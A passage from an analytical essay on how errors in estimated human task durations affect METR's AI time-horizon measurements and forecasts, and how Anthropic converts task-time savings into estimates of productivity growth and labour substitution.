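The two kinds of error therefore give opposite answers to a simple question about labels. With the noisy timings above, tasks recorded at 11 hours typically take eight. With an ideal estimator, tasks estimated at eight hours typically do take eight, because the estimator has already allowed for its own uncertainty. An AI system with a true horizon of eight hours will succeed on about half of them. (The missing information still flattens the curve somewhat, which lowers the 80% horizon.)

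A benchmark with ideal model estimates would have the correct 50% horizons and doubling time, even though the estimates look compressed when plotted against true durations. Compression lengthens the doubling time to $D/b$ when the estimator shrinks its answers more than its uncertainty justifies. AI models may well do this, since they need not be ideal estimators.

Even ideal estimates can understate growth in delegated tasks, because developers group requests by month rather than by estimated length. If the typical request doubles in length over a year but the estimator is still calibrated to last year's requests, a $b$ of 0.7 would reduce the measured growth to 1.6-fold. The apparent doubling time would be 17 months instead of 12.

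A developer can use a set of timed tasks to check for these problems, by fitting a line that predicts the logarithm of the true duration from the logarithm of the estimate. A slope of 1 means that the estimates give the right growth on a benchmark. A slope below 1 means they exaggerate it, as noisy timings do, and a slope above 1 means they understate it. Noise in the timings used for the check only adds scatter, because the timings are what the line predicts. Predicting estimates from timings instead would make even an ideal estimator look biased. The correlations in Anthropic's comparison with JIRA tickets show how well Claude's estimates followed the recorded times, but they don't give this slope.

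### METR's estimate of the damage

Correcting the illustrative 11-hour horizon to eight hours reduces it by 27%. METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions suggests a similar reduction for real frontier systems. Correcting for noise in the durations could lower their 50% horizons by about 30% (plausible range 0% to 60%) and raise their 80% horizons by about 20% (plausible range 0% to 50%).

METR can't remove the noise from its task durations, so it added more and measured the effect. It made 200 altered copies of the data for each level of extra noise, refitted the horizons and extended the resulting trend back to zero noise. This lowered the estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, implying that adding as much noise as the data already contain would raise the horizon by about 57% on average. The effect in individual copies ranged from no change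 to a 150% increase, which is why the correction is so uncertain.

A cruder check gave a smaller reduction. METR relabelled every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task, and recent systems' 50% horizons fell by 10% to 15%. This removes the most extreme overestimates but doesn't correct labels of eight hours or less, such as a two-hour task labelled as six hours.

Noise had little effect on the 50% horizons of systems older than Claude Opus 4.5. This matters for growth rates because an error that raises only the newest horizons makes progress appear to accelerate. If the horizon truly rose from five hours to eight but was measured as rising to 11, growth would appear to be 1.14 doublings instead of 0.68.

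Other choices in the analysis have effects of similar size. Until March 2026, METR's method contained a penalty that made the success curves too shallow, and removing it lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. Reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lower those horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. In one test, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were strictly better, because the curve no longer had to be shallow enough to account for failures on short tasks.

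Using the same slope for every system would limit this problem. It also predicted results on unseen task families better than the other methods METR compared. Nguyen and Fithian found that a shared slope beat METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures. After METR corrected for noise, its shared-slope and logistic fits gave horizons of 7 hours 51 minutes and 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6. That agreement is some reason to prefer a figure near eight hours to the published 12 hours.

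### An independent reanalysis

ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR drops, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

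These results fit the derivations well. A factor of 2.3 is a large error in a horizon, but it is constant, so it can't change the growth rate. Including failed attempts could change the growth rate because they are more common on long tasks, but the effect was evidently small.

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the published corrections would move a forecast as follows.

| Source of error | Change in the 50% horizon | Change in the forecast date |
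|---|---|---|
| Noise in durations (METR) | about −30%, range 0 to −60% | 1.9 months later, range 0 to 4.8 |
| Choice of success curve (METR) | up to −35% | up to 2.2 months later |
| Dropped failures (ErnestScribbler) | +28% to +47% | 1.3 to 2.0 months earlier |
| Systematic error in human times (ErnestScribbler) | factor of 2.3 either way | 4.3 months either way |
| Choice of tasks (METR) | often a factor of 2 either way | 3.6 months either way |

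The two corrections partly cancel. If they can simply be multiplied, lowering a horizon by 30% for noise and raising it by 28% to 47% for failures leaves it between 10% lower and 3% higher. Multiplying them may not be valid, since both depend on the same few long tasks. Still, applying only one will probably make the published figure less accurate.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger contractors, and has asked METR for the data. Such a bias would vary with task length, so it could change the doubling time. Suppose, for illustration, that with each tenfold increase in task length, the people doing the tasks took 20% less time relative to the average contractor. A true tenfold increase would then appear as an eightfold one, so $b$ would be about 0.9, and a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would correspond to a true one of about 3.3. If METR did give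 harder tasks to stronger contractors, horizons have been growing faster than its chart shows.

### At the edge of the task suite

The published interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12 hours, is much wider than any correction for human timing would make it. Its width comes mostly from the choice of tasks. METR repeatedly draws a new sample of task families, tasks and attempts from its data and recalculates the horizon each time. Opus 4.6 solved most of the long tasks at least sometimes, so if a sample leaves out its failures, the fitted success rate hardly falls over the range of task lengths in the suite. The 50% point then lies beyond the longest task, which takes about 30 hours, where METR has no data.

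A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. With a slope like GPT-5's, the horizon doubles when success on tasks near it rises from 50% to 64%. Across the 19 tasks in METR's suite that are longer than eight hours, that rise amounts to fewer than three extra successes. METR found that leaving out its public tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost the entire drop came from removing the five RE-Bench problems, on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems.

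Adding long tasks to a test suite narrows the uncertainty in a system's estimated horizon, but the uncertainty can be wide again for the next, stronger system. The January 2026 expansion of METR's suite cut the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. For Opus 4.6, released days later, the upper limit was 5.5 times the estimate.

The forecast date for a month-long horizon would be 4.2 months later if the starting horizon were 5.3 hours instead of 12, and 8.9 months earlier if it were 66 hours. A forecaster can narrow this range by fitting a line through many systems instead of relying on the newest one. METR says that comparisons between systems are somewhat more precise than the individual horizons because errors in the choice of tasks affect similar systems in similar ways.

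### Cotra's forecast for 2026

In mid-January 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon at about five hours, Cotra forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year. The trend since 2019, slightly less than two doublings a year, implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40.

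An increase in the time horizon from 5 hours to 24 in a year implies a doubling time of 5.3 months. The forecast's lower figure implies 7.6 months and its upper figure implies 4.0. Much of the forecast therefore depended on a judgement about which past trend to extend. The horizon would have reached about 33 hours at the 135-day doubling time that ryan_greenblatt had found for 2025, and about 50 hours at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

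The forecast looked too low within weeks. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, up from five. Those estimates give a doubling time of two months, but two noisy measurements are weak evidence of a trend. Replacing the 12 hours with METR's noise-corrected 7.6 and leaving Opus 4.5 at five gives a doubling time of about four months, close to the earlier trend.

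Cotra was cautious about the 12-hour figure but revised the forecast in March, partly because Opus 4.6 had solved so many of the longest tasks. Cotra wrote that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. The new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours on tasks like METR's.

The increase in Cotra's forecast from 24 hours to 100 can be split roughly into the effects of a higher starting point and faster growth. A rise from 12 hours to 100 in ten months means a doubling time of 3.3 months. Had Cotra kept January's 5.3-month doubling time and changed only the starting point, the new forecast would have been 44 hours. The higher starting point thus accounts for the increase from 24 hours to 44, and faster growth for the rest. On a logarithmic scale, faster growth contributes slightly more.

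Errors in the human times could have affected both parts. Starting from the noise-corrected horizon would lower the March forecast from 100 hours to 64, still well above January's 80th percentile. So there is still a case for revising the forecast upwards after METR's average correction for noise, but to a lower figure.

Later evidence favours the March forecast, but only indirectly. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best 80% horizon on METR's scale on 1 September, based on converting Epoch Capabilities Index scores into time horizons. If 50% horizons were still four to six times as long as 80% horizons, the best 50% horizon was already about 107 to 160 hours. However, the conversion extends METR's results far beyond the tasks that originally supported them, so it is weaker evidence than observing agents complete 100-hour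 tasks.

Cotra also questioned whether the measure would still make sense at that length. Much of a month-long project can be divided among several people, so the hours one person would need may overstate how hard it is. Tom, a colleague of Cotra's, suggested using the calendar time a large team would take. By that measure, a 1,000-hour project that a team could finish in two weeks would count as much shorter than a 1,000-hour project that had to be done step by step. Agents could therefore reach a forecast 1,000-hour horizon on METR's current definition well before they could do work that no team can speed up.

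### Whether the trend will continue

Even with a perfectly measured horizon, a forecaster would still be uncertain about future growth. For a steady trend, this uncertainty matters more as the target gets longer, while a constant measurement error has the same effect at any target length. Starting from 12 hours, a return to the older seven-month doubling time would have these effects.

| Target | Months at 3.6 per doubling | Months at 7 per doubling | Difference |
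|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 167 hours (a month) | 14 | 27 | 13 |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | 27 | 52 | 25 |

An error of up to a factor of 2.3 in either direction in the human durations gives a range of about 8.7 months in the forecast date at the faster growth rate, whatever the target task length. That range is wider than the gap between the dates the two growth rates give only for targets up to about 70 hours. The full published interval for Opus 4.6 gives a range of about 13 months, which is wider than that gap for targets up to about a month of work. For longer targets, which most forecasts about automating research or whole jobs involve, uncertainty about the trend matters most.

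*METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, because much of the recent gain came from rapid increases in spending on reinforcement learning, which companies couldn't sustain for long. But even two years at a 3.5-month doubling time would leave horizons about ten times as long as two years at a seven-month doubling time. It also noted that growth could speed up if AI systems began to help significantly with AI research.

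Evidence from late 2026 suggests faster growth. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate for AECI, a measure of benchmark performance, and says AI probably drove much of the gain. If growth in time horizons accelerated by the same factor, a doubling time of 3.6 months would fall to 1.9 months, and the month-long horizon would be 7 months away instead of 14. But AECI doesn't measure time horizons, and METR's estimate is quite uncertain.

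Some of the apparent acceleration in horizons may also be measurement error. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noted that 80% horizons seemed to return to a slower trend after OpenAI's o3, while 50% horizons kept rising quickly. Noisy durations and overly shallow curves would produce this divergence by raising the newest 50% horizons and lowering the 80% ones. The divergence could also be real, if new systems can now do much longer tasks but have not become equally reliable on them.

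Growth may not follow a fixed doubling time. METR found that an exponential curve fitted horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve. However, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four statistical models to METR's results and found that they described the existing data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

Suppose each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months. The first three doublings take 9.8 months, compared with 10.8 at a constant doubling time, and ordinary noise in the horizons could hide that difference. But a rise from 12 hours to a year's work would take about 19 months instead of 27. If each doubling took 10% longer than the one before, the same rise would take about 37 months.

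In the accelerating case the times of all future doublings add up to

$$\frac{3.6}{1 - 0.9} = 36 \text{ months}$$

so the horizon would pass every finite length within three years. METR notes that there is a good argument for eventual growth of this kind, because an AI system that could do anything a person can would have no limit on the length of its tasks. The argument doesn't establish when such growth would begin or how fast it would be. In a forecasting model by AI Futures, the setting for how the difficulty of successive doublings changes can move the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. That range is about 60 times as large as the 4.3-month shift from a 2.3-fold error in human durations.

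Forecasts can also fail because the work they predict differs from the work in the benchmarks. Naam compares 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with estimates from companies' internal use. Naam finds that, for the same models, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the estimates from OpenAI and 41 times as long as those from Google. If the gap stayed at 33 times, the forecast date would be about 18 months later at the current doubling time. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

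Errors in human task times probably explain at most a small part of a 33-fold gap, since the large systematic error that ErnestScribbler tested was only 2.3-fold. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in the tasks and in what counts as success, as in the earlier comparison of OpenAI's unaided success rates with METR's horizons. Comparing horizons at 80% success magnifies these differences, because if success falls slowly as tasks get longer, the 80% horizon can be far shorter than the 50% horizon. Naam's comparison is therefore a weak test of METR's task times, but it is a good reason not to treat a forecast for benchmark tasks as a forecast for ordinary research work.

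## From task time to labour substitution

To claim that AI replaces labour, one has to know not only how long a task takes a person, but also how long people now spend on it, how much of a job it makes up and what they do with the time they save. Anthropic's November 2025 study works through the whole calculation, from single Claude.ai conversations to growth in US labour productivity.

### From one conversation to the whole economy

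Claude estimates that the average task takes 1.4 hours without AI and that AI reduces task time by about 80%. A task with exactly those figures would take about 17 minutes with AI, a saving of about 67 minutes.

| Quantity | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 84 minutes | Claude's estimate |
| Time with AI | 17 minutes | Claude's estimate |
| Saving | 67 minutes, or 80% | the two estimates above |
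| Cost of the work without AI | $55 | Claude's time estimate and official wage data |
| Task's share of an occupation's time | 23% for programmers writing and maintaining code | Claude's estimate |
| Occupation's share of all US wages | varies | official wage data |

Claude also matches each conversation to an occupational task, so the calculation relies on its judgement at four points. Anthropic checked only the estimates of time without AI, comparing them with recorded times for the software tickets described earlier.

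Anthropic adds up the savings using Hulten's theorem, an economic result about how much an improvement in one activity adds to total output. Suppose an economy spends 2% of its wages on writing invoices, and invoices become 10% cheaper to write. Output rises by about 0.2% (10% of 2%), because the people who write invoices have more time for other work. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) used a version of the theorem to estimate AI's effect on GDP from the fraction of tasks affected and the average cost saving.

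Simple multiplication works only for small savings. For large ones, Anthropic takes the natural logarithm of the speed-up, which treats the saving as a long series of small ones. The total gain is

$$G = \sum_o w_o \sum_k s_{ok}\,\ln\frac{t^0_k}{t^1_k}$$

where $w_o$ is occupation $o$'s share of all wages, $s_{ok}$ is the share of its working time spent on task $k$, and $t^0_k$ and $t^1_k$ are the times without and with AI. If programmers wrote and maintained code five times as fast, that task would add $0.23 \times \ln 5 \approx 0.37$ to the sum for programmers. Tasks that don't appear in the conversations add nothing.

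METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives a shorter version that reaches almost the same total. People regularly use Claude for tasks that make up about 11% of US work, weighted by wages, so

$$0.11 \times \ln 5 \approx 0.18$$

Spread over ten years, that is the 1.8% a year that Anthropic reports, which would double the rate of labour productivity growth since 2019. Software developers contribute 19% of the 1.8%. The figure assumes that the whole economy adopts AI within ten years, but that the models get no better than they were in 2025. Anthropic says it isn't a prediction.

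### When the time without AI is wrong

If Claude estimates every task at $c$ times its true length, the doubling time doesn't change, but each logarithmic gain in this sum is too large by $\ln c$.

Suppose Claude estimates that a report would take 60 minutes without AI and took 12 with it. The estimated saving is 80%, and the speed-up is fivefold. If the report would really have taken 30 minutes without AI, the saving is 60% and the speed-up is 2.5-fold. The logarithmic gain falls from 1.61 to 0.92, or by 43%. If Claude overstated the time without AI twofold for every task, the 1.8% a year would fall to about 1.0%.

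The same error matters more where the reported saving is smaller. A reported saving of 50% would disappear, because the task would take as long with AI as without it. Claude overstated the time for short software tickets and understated it for long ones. The same pattern across other tasks would therefore distort comparisons between occupations as well as the total.

The error cancels if Claude overstates the time with AI by the same factor. There is little reason to expect that, because the two estimates rely on different information. For the time without AI, Claude estimates how long a professional would take to do the work, whereas for the time with AI it has to infer from the messages how long the user spent reading, thinking and typing.

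### Why trials find smaller savings

Anthropic notes that randomised trials have typically found smaller savings, and lists results of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, along with negative results such as METR's developer trial. One can put each positive figure into the short version of the calculation, as if it applied to the same 11% of work.

| Time saved | Speed-up | Logarithmic gain | Implied productivity growth per year |
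|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (Claude's estimate) | 5.0 | 1.61 | 1.8% |
| 56% | 2.3 | 0.82 | 0.9% |
| 40% | 1.7 | 0.51 | 0.6% |
| 26% | 1.35 | 0.30 | 0.3% |
| 14% | 1.16 | 0.15 | 0.2% |

Even the largest saving in these trials implies only half of Anthropic's figure. The trials cover different kinds of work, so the table shows how sensitive the result is to the saving but doesn't establish the correct figure.

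Part of the gap may come from work that people do after the conversation. The prompt tells Claude to include time spent reviewing the output and doing directly relevant work outside the chat, but Claude has only the transcript. In the 84-minute example, 17 more minutes of checking would cut the saving from 80% to about 60%, and 50 more minutes of rework instead would cut it to 20%. Users may also continue the same work in a later conversation.

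People also choose when to use Claude. Say an office worker writes ten memos that each take an hour by hand. The worker writes three of them with Claude, five times as fast, and the other seven without it because they depend on things only the worker knows. The ten memos now take 7.6 hours, a saving of 24%. A trial that assigned all ten could find about that saving. The Claude transcripts would show a saving of 80%, which is also correct but covers only the three memos written with Claude.

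Anthropic applies the 80% to all the time people spend on an occupational task such as preparing memos and reports, but the conversations cover only the memos people chose to use Claude for. METR thinks this probably makes the 1.8% an overestimate.

The trials may also have used weaker models than the ones in Anthropic's sample. Nobody has separated these explanations, but METR has suggested that it would help to apply the transcript method to people in a randomised trial and compare the time savings from the two methods.

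### Counting failures

In January 2026, Anthropic recalculated the figure with the larger Claude.ai and API samples described earlier. It first got 1.8 percentage points a year from each sample. It then multiplied each task's gain by the share of attempts that Claude judged successful, which averaged 67% on Claude.ai and 49% on the API. This lowered the estimate to 1.2 points for Claude.ai and 1.0 for the API.

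This adjustment treats a failed attempt as if it cost nothing. Anthropic points out that the method makes sense if a task has several parts and people use AI only for the parts where it works. But suppose a person tries the whole task with AI and has to start again by hand when it fails. If $p$ is the success rate, the average speed-up is

$$\frac{t^0}{t^1 + (1-p)\,t^0}$$

With a fivefold speed-up and a success rate of 67%, this comes to only 1.9. If every task were like that, the 1.8 points would fall to about 0.7 for Claude.ai and, with the API's success rate, to about 0.4. The real loss is probably between the two methods' estimates, since people can often reuse part of a failed attempt.

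The starting figure of 1.8 is less solid than the agreement between the two studies suggests. Anthropic counted a task's time saving only if the task appeared in at least 200 of the million conversations, and it chose that minimum because it reproduced the earlier result. A minimum of 15 would have given about 5 points a year. The choice of minimum changes the estimate more than counting failures does. Fifteen conversations in a million show that somebody uses Claude for a task, but they're weak evidence that everyone who does the task could save the estimated time.

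### METR's estimate from agent transcripts

Chat transcripts leave out much of the work that people now delegate. METR tried to measure time saved with coding agents in the exploratory Claude Code study described earlier for its model estimates. METR calculated a daily time savings factor (time without AI divided by time with it) for each of seven staff members.

METR measured how long people worked with AI by splitting the day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was using several agents. This is more direct than asking a model to estimate the time, but it misses time spent reading code without sending a message, and it counts a five-second message as ten minutes.

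The time savings factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13, including statistical uncertainty. The person with the highest factor, 11.6, ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once and used Claude Code for about 11 hours on a typical active day. The person with the lowest, 2.1, rarely ran more than one agent and used it for a little over an hour a day. Running agents in parallel may explain much of the difference, but a sample of seven people is too small to show this.

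METR calls these factors a soft upper bound on how much more productive the staff became, partly because the model probably overestimated how long the tasks would take unaided. Its estimates assumed a generic experienced engineer, but staff tend to do tasks they specialise in and would finish sooner. When METR asked several staff how much faster they had worked that day, every answer was below the calculated factor.

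The factor also covers only the part of the day spent with the agent. In METR's example, a researcher codes for four hours with a factor of 4 and spends four hours in meetings. This eight-hour day contains 20 hours of human-equivalent work, so the overall factor is 2.5. But if the researcher split the day the same way before AI, the work done in one of those earlier days would now take five hours instead of eight, a factor of only 1.6.

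METR later surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR says there are reasons to doubt the size of this effect. The estimate is closer to the bottom of the transcript range than the top, but the survey and the transcripts cover different people. METR's developer trial also showed that people can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

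### Tasks people do only because they are cheap

The researcher's two factors differ because AI changes what people choose to do. Another of METR's examples shows how large the difference can be. An engineer spends half of an eight-hour day on documents, which take an hour each, and half on code changes, which take five hours each. AI then cuts the time for a code change to one hour, and the engineer still spends half the day on each.

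The engineer used to finish four documents and 0.8 of a code change in a day. With AI, that work would take 4.8 hours, so the engineer is 1.67 times as fast on the old tasks. The engineer now finishes four documents and four code changes in a day, which would have taken 24 hours without AI, so the engineer is three times as fast on the new tasks. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times code changes, it is now 2.24 times as high.

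*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the gain in value lies between the other two figures. The main assumption is that people divide their time in the way that produces the most value, which requires knowing how much AI speeds up each task.

Epoch AI found days like the engineer's in the Codex repository. In the second quarter of 2026, core contributors produced changes that would have taken one engineer more than 24 hours without AI on 8% of the days they worked. The share was 2% in the second quarter of 2025, though that was only two days out of 101, and 1% or less in the third and fourth quarters of 2025. Nobody could do more than 24 hours of work by hand in a day. Without AI, the engineers would have built less or built something different, so Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved.

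METR calls work that people do only because AI has made it easy "Cadillac tasks". The highest factor in the transcript study, 196, came from a session in which a staff member sent two messages and asked the agent to assess 23 software tools. The model estimated that the work would take a person about 13 hours. Without the agent, the staff member might have assessed only a few tools, or none.

Suppose someone has an agent build a personal app that would take 100 hours to write by hand. With the agent it takes one hour, and the person would have been willing to spend at most three hours on it. The time savings method counts 99 hours saved, but the person is better off by only two hours. If the app had been worth 100 hours of work, the person would probably have built it already.

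The record of the task shows only that the app was worth between one and 100 hours of work. Knowing whether the person would have built it with earlier tools can narrow that range. *Formal Uplift* reports that one of its authors started building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt, and hadn't thought it worth the effort with earlier AI tools. If those tools would have cut the work to ten hours, the app was worth less than ten hours of work.

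Such tasks are common enough to matter. METR cites an internal Anthropic survey in which 27% of the work done with Claude would not have been done without it. For one METR staff member, such work made up 47% of the estimated unaided time, but this estimate is based on only eight code changes.

Nobody spent time on these tasks before AI, so Hulten's theorem would exclude them if Anthropic could apply it to them separately. But Anthropic measures time savings on the tasks people chose after AI arrived, and weights them by how people divided their time before it. A large saving on low-value new tasks can therefore count as if it applied to the old ones.

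### Why completed hours are not hours replaced

Even when people would have done a task anyway, an agent that completes eight hours of work frees less than eight hours of their time. Someone may spend half an hour writing the instructions and an hour and a half reviewing the result, which leaves a saving of six hours. If the agent fails at one such task in four and the person redoes it from scratch, the average saving falls to four hours. Mertens and colleagues say their success rates don't translate directly into automated jobs, partly because of "last mile" costs, the expense of getting a general model to work in a particular workplace.

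People also seem to stay involved in the more valuable work. In a June 2026 report, Anthropic compared work conversations about tasks from the highest-paid third of occupations with those from the lowest-paid third. Claude produced 1.34 times as much output per turn on the higher-paid group's tasks, but users took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic reads this as closer to assisting workers than displacing them. However, the number of turns only roughly measures how much labour people put in.

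#### Tasks that remain

A home inspector who writes reports five times as fast still has to drive to each house. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Report writing can't make up for visits, so the inspector's elasticity is close to zero. Someone who could do well by switching almost entirely to the faster task has an elasticity above 1.

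Anthropic's figure of 1.8 points is based on an elasticity of exactly 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, it gets 0.7 to 0.9 points. Adjusting for failures makes that 0.8 for Claude.ai and 0.6 for the API. With an elasticity of 1.5, it gets 2.2 to 2.6 points before adjusting for failures.

The lower elasticity has some support. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that models of AI-driven growth usually set the elasticity between 0.5 and 0.67. But those values come from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour across whole economies, which are weak evidence about tasks within one person's job.

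Anthropic's formula may also exaggerate the bottleneck. It weights each task by the time workers spent on it before AI, which amounts to assuming that they keep the same timetable. Suppose half of a job becomes five times as fast and the elasticity is 0.5. On the old timetable, output rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.5}{5} + 0.5\right)^{-1} \approx 1.67$$

If the worker moves time from the fast half to the slow half in the best possible way, it rises by

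$$\left(\frac{0.5}{\sqrt5} + 0.5\right)^{-2} \approx 1.91$$

With an elasticity of 1, the gain would be 2.24-fold, so the slow half still limits it, but by less than the formula implies.

The share of working time AI can cover matters more than the number of tasks it can do. Claude covers only two of data entry workers' nine tasks, but one of them is entering data, which takes up most of their day. It covers half of microbiologists' tasks, but not the laboratory work they spend the most time on.

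#### Demand and reorganised work

When a task becomes cheaper, people usually want more of it. If the time per task falls by a factor of $s$ and demand has elasticity $\varepsilon$, meaning that a 1% fall in cost raises the amount demanded by about $\varepsilon$%, total hours spent on the task change by a factor of

$$s^{\,\varepsilon-1}$$

With a fivefold speed-up and an elasticity of 0.5, hours fall by 55%. With an elasticity of 1.5, they more than double.

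Anthropic's calculation assumes an elasticity of 1. Cunningham and Whitfill explain that the logarithm in Hulten's formula is exact only if demand for a task grows in proportion as its cost falls. If a task took a fifth of the time, people would do five times as much of it and spend the same number of hours on it. Under that assumption, the 1.8% a year is extra output from the same labour, with no labour replaced.

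Companies may also reorganise the work. Anthropic notes that the largest gains from technologies such as electricity came when firms changed how they produced things, and that its method can't predict such changes. A software team might drop a weekly planning meeting because it can now build three versions of a feature and compare them. The hours saved by dropping the meeting would not appear in any transcript. Two of the three versions could also be unnecessary work, but an estimator would count the full time a human would need to build all three.

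### What employment data add

If AI were replacing a large share of people's working hours, the effect should eventually appear in employment data. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic looked for such an effect using a measure they call observed exposure. This is roughly the share of an occupation's working time spent on tasks people already use Claude for at work, with automated use counted fully and collaborative use counted at half.

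This tests only part of the inference from task time to labour replaced, because the measure uses Claude's estimates of how workers divide their time but not its estimates of how long the task in each conversation would take. Computer programmers have the highest exposure, at 75%. If AI were used for all of that work and cut the time it takes by 80%, and demand stayed the same, 60% of programmers' hours would no longer be needed.

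Massenkoff and McCrory compared the most exposed quarter of US workers with the 30% who have no exposure, using a government household survey. The gap in unemployment between the two groups had hardly changed since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They estimate that they could have detected a difference of about one percentage point, so a rise in the exposed group's unemployment from 3% to 6% would have been visible.

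The result is good evidence that AI had not caused mass unemployment in these occupations by early 2026, but much weaker evidence about smaller effects. Exposure shows that people use Claude for a task, but they may use it in only a tenth of cases. A company can also cut hours or leave posts unfilled without making anyone unemployed.

Hiring data provide weak evidence of the last of these. After ChatGPT's release, workers aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations at a rate that was on average 14% lower than in 2022, relative to unexposed occupations. The result was barely statistically significant, and there was no such fall among older workers. Anthropic also cites a study of ADP payroll records by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that employment in exposed occupations fell by 6% to 16% for the same age group, mostly because hiring slowed. The two studies use different data,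 which makes the pattern more credible. But some of the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to education, and neither result shows that AI took over the work they would have done.

Payroll records can show whether a company hires fewer people, pays for fewer hours or changes wages, but not what its employees do all day. Time-use data could show this if workers recorded their hours by task before and after they started using AI. Those measurements could replace Claude's estimates of how workers divide their time. They could also show whether the 67 minutes saved in the earlier example went to checking, more reports or something else.

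The most useful study would combine the two and give agents to randomly chosen teams first. Suppose a model estimates that in one month a team's agents completed tasks that would take people 800 hours. If the team's paid hours fell by 80 that month compared with teams without agents, while its output stayed the same, the agents would have replaced 80 hours of labour, a tenth of the estimated task time.
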